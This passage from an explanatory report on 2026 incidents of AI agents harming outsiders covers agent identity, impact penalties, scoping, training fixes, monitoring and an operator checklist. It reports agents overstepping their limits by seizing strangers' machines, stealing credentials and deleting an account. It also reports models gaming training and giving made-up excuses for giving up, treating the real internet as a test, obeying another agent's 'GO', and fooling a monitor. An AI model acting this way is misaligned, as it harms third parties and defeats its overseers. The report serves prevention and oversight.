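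Companies must also keep the records long enough for victims to request them. Chan and colleagues reported in early 2024 that a Google service for customers who wanted no logging still kept records for 72 hours. If the operator in July had used a service with that limit, the records from the first days of the intrusion would have been gone by the time Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Longer storage would help victims but expose more of what ordinary users do. A company could reduce this conflict by preserving the relevant records as soon as a victim reports an intrusion, before anyone decides whether to hand them over.

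Cloud companies could be a second source of information. They can notice a very large group of agents by the computing power it uses, and could then ask the customer how it labels and monitors the agents, but they would be less likely to notice a single agent. In July, Modal could have identified the customer who rented the container, but that customer was another victim.

Websites can make some stolen credentials less useful by tying a login token to a private key on the owner's device and rejecting the token unless the visitor proves that it holds the key. If the logins that OpenAI's agents found in public had been tied to keys this way, they would not have worked without the matching keys. This method protects the owner whether or not the agent labels itself, and is probably the most useful of these measures against the misuse of exposed logins.

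It helps less once an agent controls the machine that holds the key. *AI Identity* describes a partial remedy, in which a secure store keeps the credentials and gives programs only a reference to them. An intruder on the machine could still use the reference there, but could not copy the credential and use it elsewhere. With such a store, Hugging Face might still have lost control of some services for two and a half days, but the agents might not have been able to take dozens of its keys.

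### Privacy

An identity system can reveal a lot about people who have harmed no one. If agents shop, search and write messages for their users, records of the agents' activity also show what those users buy, look up and write. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider could build a profile of a person from the sites their agent visits. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a national identity system for agents in China, adds that individuals and small businesses have good reason not to reveal their legal names to every platform, because platforms have often used such information to their own advantage.

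The paper's title refers to "split-knowledge binding". Splitting knowledge generally means that no single organisation holds everything needed to connect an action with a name. For example, a website might have the agent's label while a registry has the operator's name. This protects people from a website that tries to identify them or a single data leak, but less well from a government that can order both organisations to cooperate.

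Another protection is to give the agent a different label at each site, so that sites cannot combine their records to follow a user. But two companies attacked by the same agent would then see unrelated labels and might not realise they were investigating the same intruder. Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations partly because both had found the same account at Organization 1. With separate labels, victims would need the agent's provider or an intermediary to match the labels for them.

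While an attack is under way, it is enough for the agent's provider to receive a warning and stop the agent. The victim may not need the operator's name until they seek compensation or the police investigate. A system could therefore accept warnings from any victim within minutes but require a court order, or a similar check, before revealing a private individual's name. Companies have a weaker claim to anonymity, and an operator like OpenAI could put its name on the label.

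### Small operators and gatekeepers

Someone who runs an agent on their own computer has no large provider to supply a label. If important services required one, that person might have to switch to a commercial agent or stop using those services. Chan and colleagues suggest a service for agents modeled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites free security certificates. This would keep small and open-source operators from being shut out.

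Free automatic labels would also be easy to throw away. A label that anyone can get in a minute is useful for recognising a regular visitor but of little use for identifying who will pay for damage. Stronger checks would exclude more people, so it makes sense to accept free labels for reading public pages and ask for a verified identity only for riskier actions, such as transferring money or publishing software that other people's computers will install.

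Whoever decides which labels count would gain considerable power. A few companies dominate both cloud computing and advanced models, and Chan and colleagues worry that users could feel forced to choose agents from approved providers, even if those providers monitored them excessively. Websites could also use labels to exclude competitors. Amazon, which went to court to keep out Perplexity's shopping agent, could block agents more easily if they all identified themselves. The IETF draft limits this danger somewhat, because any operator can publish a key at its own web address without a central authority's approval. But a large website could still accept only the addresses it chooses.

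Organisations that certify agents could also be unreliable. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Untrustworthy sites may have had the most to gain from certification, and careless operators of agents could want it for the same reason.

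### Forged and stolen identifiers

Signatures make it difficult to forge somebody else's label, but a thief who has the private key can produce valid signatures. The IETF draft has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The owner can remove the key from the published list, but each website may keep accepting it until the site next updates its copy of the list. In the draft's sample, a website may keep its copy for a day.

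An agent could steal a signing key the way OpenAI's agents took credentials from Hugging Face. The key's owner would then appear to have signed the attack, and could find this harder to explain than a shared network address because people trust signatures more. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users may lack the money or expertise to challenge a false accusation, and advise investigators not to rely on a label alone.

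## Making agents less likely to harm outsiders

An agent whose objective leaves out other people has no reason to spare them, so an obvious remedy is to put them in. Researchers tried this with simple learning agents years before the 2026 incidents. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form of most proposals:

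reward = task reward − λ × impact

Impact is how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, usually the world in which it did nothing. The weight λ sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of impact. Penalizing impact is attractive because the designer doesn't have to list every possible harm in advance.

### Two measures of impact

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by changes in what the agent itself could go on to achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals besides its task. For each extra goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up the differences from doing nothing (∅):

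penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises:

task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The division expresses the penalty as a fraction of what the agent could already achieve. The absolute value makes gains in ability count as much as losses. This helps protect third parties, because access to a stranger's login or machine usually increases what an agent can do.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead count what others can still achieve after the agent has finished. The agent receives α₁ times its ordinary task reward. When it finishes, leaving the world in state s′, it also receives:

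γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

V(s′) is the future reward that somebody else can expect in the world the agent leaves behind. The agent may not know who that person is or what they want, so it averages over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability P(V). The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's, respectively.

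This version also rewards the agent for helping people, which can distract it from its task. A variant replaces V(s′) with the lower of V(s′) and V's value before the agent started. The agent then loses reward for leaving someone worse off but gains nothing for leaving them better off, which is closer to what a stranger can reasonably demand.

### The weight at which an agent waits

Suppose an agent needs a second computer. It can take over a stranger's machine and finish at once, earning a task reward of 1, or wait for an approved machine and finish late, earning 0.6. The numbers are invented, and each option counts as a single step with no discounting.

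For attainable utility preservation, suppose the extra goals are storing files, running programs and reaching other computers. An agent that waits could score 5, 3 and 2 on these goals, a total of 10. With the stranger's machine, it could score 7, 6 and 5. The scores change by a total of 8, so the penalty is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. For the considerate objective, suppose the owner would get 2 points of use from the machine if the agent left it alone and none otherwise, and that α₁ is 1.

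| | Task reward alone | Attainable utility preservation | Considerate objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the stranger's machine | 1 | 1 − 0.8λ | 1 |
| Wait for the approved machine | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 2α₂ |
| The agent waits if | Never | λ is above 0.5 | α₂ is above 0.2 |

The two methods protect outsiders in different cases. If the owner hardly uses the machine and would lose only 0.1, the considerate agent takes it unless α₂ is above 4, while the threshold for attainable utility preservation stays at 0.5. Deleting a stranger's account, as Opus 4.7 did, hardly changes what the agent can do, so attainable utility preservation would barely penalise it unless one of the extra goals involved that account. But the considerate objective would count the loss to the account's owner.

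The considerate agent must also believe that the owner exists. If the agent in the example thinks there is only a 5% chance that the machine has an owner (the probability Mythos 5 once gave that its target was real), the expected loss falls from 2 to 0.1 and the threshold for α₂ rises from 0.2 to 4. At 1%, the threshold rises to 20. Biased reasoning about whether the owner exists could therefore make this kind of penalty ineffective, even if the agent gave real people plenty of weight.

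### Results in small simulated worlds

Turner and colleagues tested their method, attainable utility preservation, in five simple grid games. In one, the direct route to the goal pushed a crate into a corner where nobody could get it out. In another, the direct route ran into a person. An ordinary learning agent caused the unwanted side effect in three of the five games. The full version of the method got the best result in all five, although it planned ahead with a perfect model of each game. A version that learned by trial and error passed four, but disabled its own off-switch in the fifth.

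The extra goals were random, and as few as five were enough, which suggests that a designer may not need to know what an outsider values. The penalty's weight, λ, had to be chosen more carefully. Reaching the main goal ended the game, so the agent could no longer pursue any of the extra goals, and the penalty for finishing was exactly 1 before weighting. The net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and an agent with a weight above 1 never finished.

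Alamdari and colleagues put two agents in a game where each had to make a box in a factory that had only one key. The first agent could return the key on its way out or leave with it. An agent lost a point for each step, so all the rewards were negative.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
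| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent lost 1 point by returning the key and spared the second agent a loss of 90, so even a tiny weight was enough. Agents may be able to avoid some real harms with just as little loss. Attacking Hugging Face didn't improve the test scores of OpenAI's agents, though they didn't have that information.

A very large weight caused other problems. In another game, a garden's owner lost 20 points if an agent crossed it. An agent that gave the owner a weight of 10 gave up 50 points to protect the garden with a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

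### Why the formulas have not carried over

In these games, a program can calculate the penalty for every move. Developers use rewards to train language models, but the models normally choose actions from habits learned in training rather than by calculating a reward. A penalty can still help shape those habits or screen the actions an agent proposes, but someone first has to decide what to measure.

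Choosing the baseline is one difficulty. Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it is not safe for an agent driving a car on a motorway. Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted can also lead the agent to undo its own work. For example, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

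Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. But once an agent has taken over a stranger's machine, keeping it adds no penalty, while handing it back would count as a new impact. Lindner and colleagues want a baseline that allows good kinds of undoing and prevents bad ones. With third parties, it can be hard to tell the two apart. Deleting files from a stranger's account may help the owner or destroy evidence the owner needs.

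Measuring impact on the open internet is even harder. When Mythos 5 published its package, nobody had listed the 15 machines that would install it or estimated what their owners would lose. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not work out how to get realistic probabilities for other people's goals or put different people's gains and losses on one scale. Lindner and colleagues add that in a complicated world almost any action has large and unpredictable effects. Weighting impact heavily enough to prevent serious harm may stop the agent from doing anything, and an agent that predicts consequences better will find more reasons to do nothing.

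There is some evidence that the penalty makes language-model agents solve fewer tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the penalty to a coding agent, which solved 29% of its tasks without it and about 14% at a strict setting.

### A written scope and a way to stop

Developers mostly use rougher methods, starting with telling the agent what it may access. Since August, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in the prompt. It wants these written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, whereas a claim becomes false. In Anthropic's own tests, the false claim may have encouraged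 its models to treat the real internet as a simulation.

The scope should also identify systems by their exact addresses. Opus 4.7 confused a real company with a fictional one of almost the same name, and permission to attack "the company" would not have prevented that mistake.

Even a clear instruction can become less effective over a long run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns right after Anthropic reminded it of its scope, but in only 55% after one turn of its own work and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it stopped in none. A scope stated only at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore have little effect by the end. Software could repeat the scope before each risky action, but these figures come from single reminders, and a model might learn to ignore constant ones.

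Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it. Testers can't always do this when they are testing the limits of what models can do, so agents also need a permitted way to give up. The internal research model always used this option when its target had just disappeared, but when Anthropic restarted it from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of reruns. The option seems to work best before a model has put much effort into finding another way.

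Letting agents give up can also lead them to do so without good reason. Anthropic examined training episodes in which Mythos 5 had justified not following a rule or constraint, and 18.6% of them involved a made-up excuse for giving up. Developers therefore need to check that an obstacle is real before rewarding an agent for stopping. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes automated graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary.

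### Changing what training rewards

Anthropic had found problems in its training tasks well before it discovered the intrusions. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after seeing signs that the model was cheating. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as rewarding cheating, and reinstated those only after fixing them. Some flawed tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

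Some of Mythos 5's training tasks used simulated websites where the intended solution was unavailable. In about 1 in 4,000 of its training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the website was fake. In one episode, it decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a test environment.

The website really was fake, so nobody lost money, but a model that learns this excuse may use it on a real website. Anthropic suspects that training in so many simulations biases its models towards concluding that they are in one, but it has not found a definite cause. This kind of excuse became less common as Mythos 5's training went on.

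Removing bad tasks stops training from rewarding harmful shortcuts. Alignment training also rewards restraint. For example, Anthropic makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, then rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get past the obstacle.

Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind, and another without them but with a penalty for asking the user unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. Weak evidence also suggested that the alignment tasks made the first version lazier. Anthropic chose the second version but now considers removing the tasks a mistake. The choice shows how a developer can give outsiders' interests too little weight without meaning them harm. Employees and customers notice when an agent stops too often,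 but much of the harm from an agent that fails to stop falls on other people.

A later experiment is the best evidence that these tasks help. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued its training with a wider range of alignment tasks. Another AI model then scored how biased the copy's reasoning was in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (least biased) to 10.

| Version of Mythos 5 | Mean score | Median score |
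|---|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 | 6 |
| Final version | 4.1 | 4 |
| Version with more alignment tasks | 2.8 | 2 |

The last two versions started from the same copy, which makes this a cleaner comparison than one between different generations of models. It may still slightly overstate the benefit of the extra training, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to bring out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and its other released models. The scores also measure how a model reasons, not how often it harms anyone. Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company, so less biased reasoning about whether the target was real would not have stopped it.

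OpenAI is expanding its training on the harm that unauthorised access can do to third parties, and is teaching agents to distrust instructions from unverified sources. In July one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

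### Testing and monitoring

Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never given a model a hacking exercise with both mixed evidence about whether the setting was real and no solution within scope. It now includes such exercises in its standard tests, and Mythos 5 does far worse on them than newer models. Anthropic is also adapting its tests to cover groups of agents and runs of thousands of turns.

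One such exercise is not enough, because a model that behaves well in one situation can behave badly in another. Anthropic replayed the moments just before its models' harmful actions with other models. Opus 5 held back every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package. But it almost never held back at the point where the research model had turned to its neighbours' machines, while the older Opus 4.6 held back there about 85% of the time. Each replay lasted a single turn and began with another model's reasoning, so these results do not estimate how Opus 5 would behave from the start. Still, a developer that ran only the first replay could have thought it had solved the problem.

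Developers also monitor agents during or after a run, but a monitor can accept an agent's excuses too readily. One of Anthropic's monitors mostly accepted Mythos 5's excuse that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged far more of the model's actions when it could not see the model's reasoning. But hiding the reasoning does not fully solve the problem, because in the research model's run, the same monitor detected the harm only because the model eventually wrote about it. It would be safer to check the actions and the reasoning separately and alert a person if either looks wrong.

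The person who receives the alert also has to act on it. In late June, OpenAI's staff investigated suspicious activity and decided the test could continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### A checklist for operators

An operator that did not train the model can still choose its task, instructions and access. The steps below are based on the incidents and the developers' new rules. Following them would help an operator show that it had taken reasonable care.

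Before a run:

1. List the systems, accounts and data the agent may use, and get permission from their owners. Put the list in the instructions and forbid everything else.
2. Check that the task has a solution and that the target is working. If nobody knows whether the task is possible, tell the agent so.
3. Give the agent a way to stop without penalty, and try it out.
4. Confirm that the agent's real access matches the list, even if a contractor built the set-up.
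5. Run the agent on a simulated version of the task with no permitted solution, and see what it does.
6. Choose someone who can stop the run at any hour and someone who will contact outsiders if it harms them.
7. Store the records where the agent cannot change them, and keep them long enough for a victim to ask for them.

After a harm:

1. Stop the run and any others that use the same set-up.
2. Save the records, and copy anything the agent left on other people's systems before removing it.
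3. Trace every login, machine and file the agent used to its owner, and search earlier runs for similar behaviour. The victim of Anthropic's January incident waited about seven months for a warning.
4. Notify third parties as soon as their accounts or data may be at risk, through the service if the owner is unknown.
5. Tell each of them what the agent did and which credentials to replace. Give them a contact and offer the relevant records.
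6. Test the repair before restarting. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July after repairing the internal system its agents had broken into, and agents were back on the public internet early the next day.
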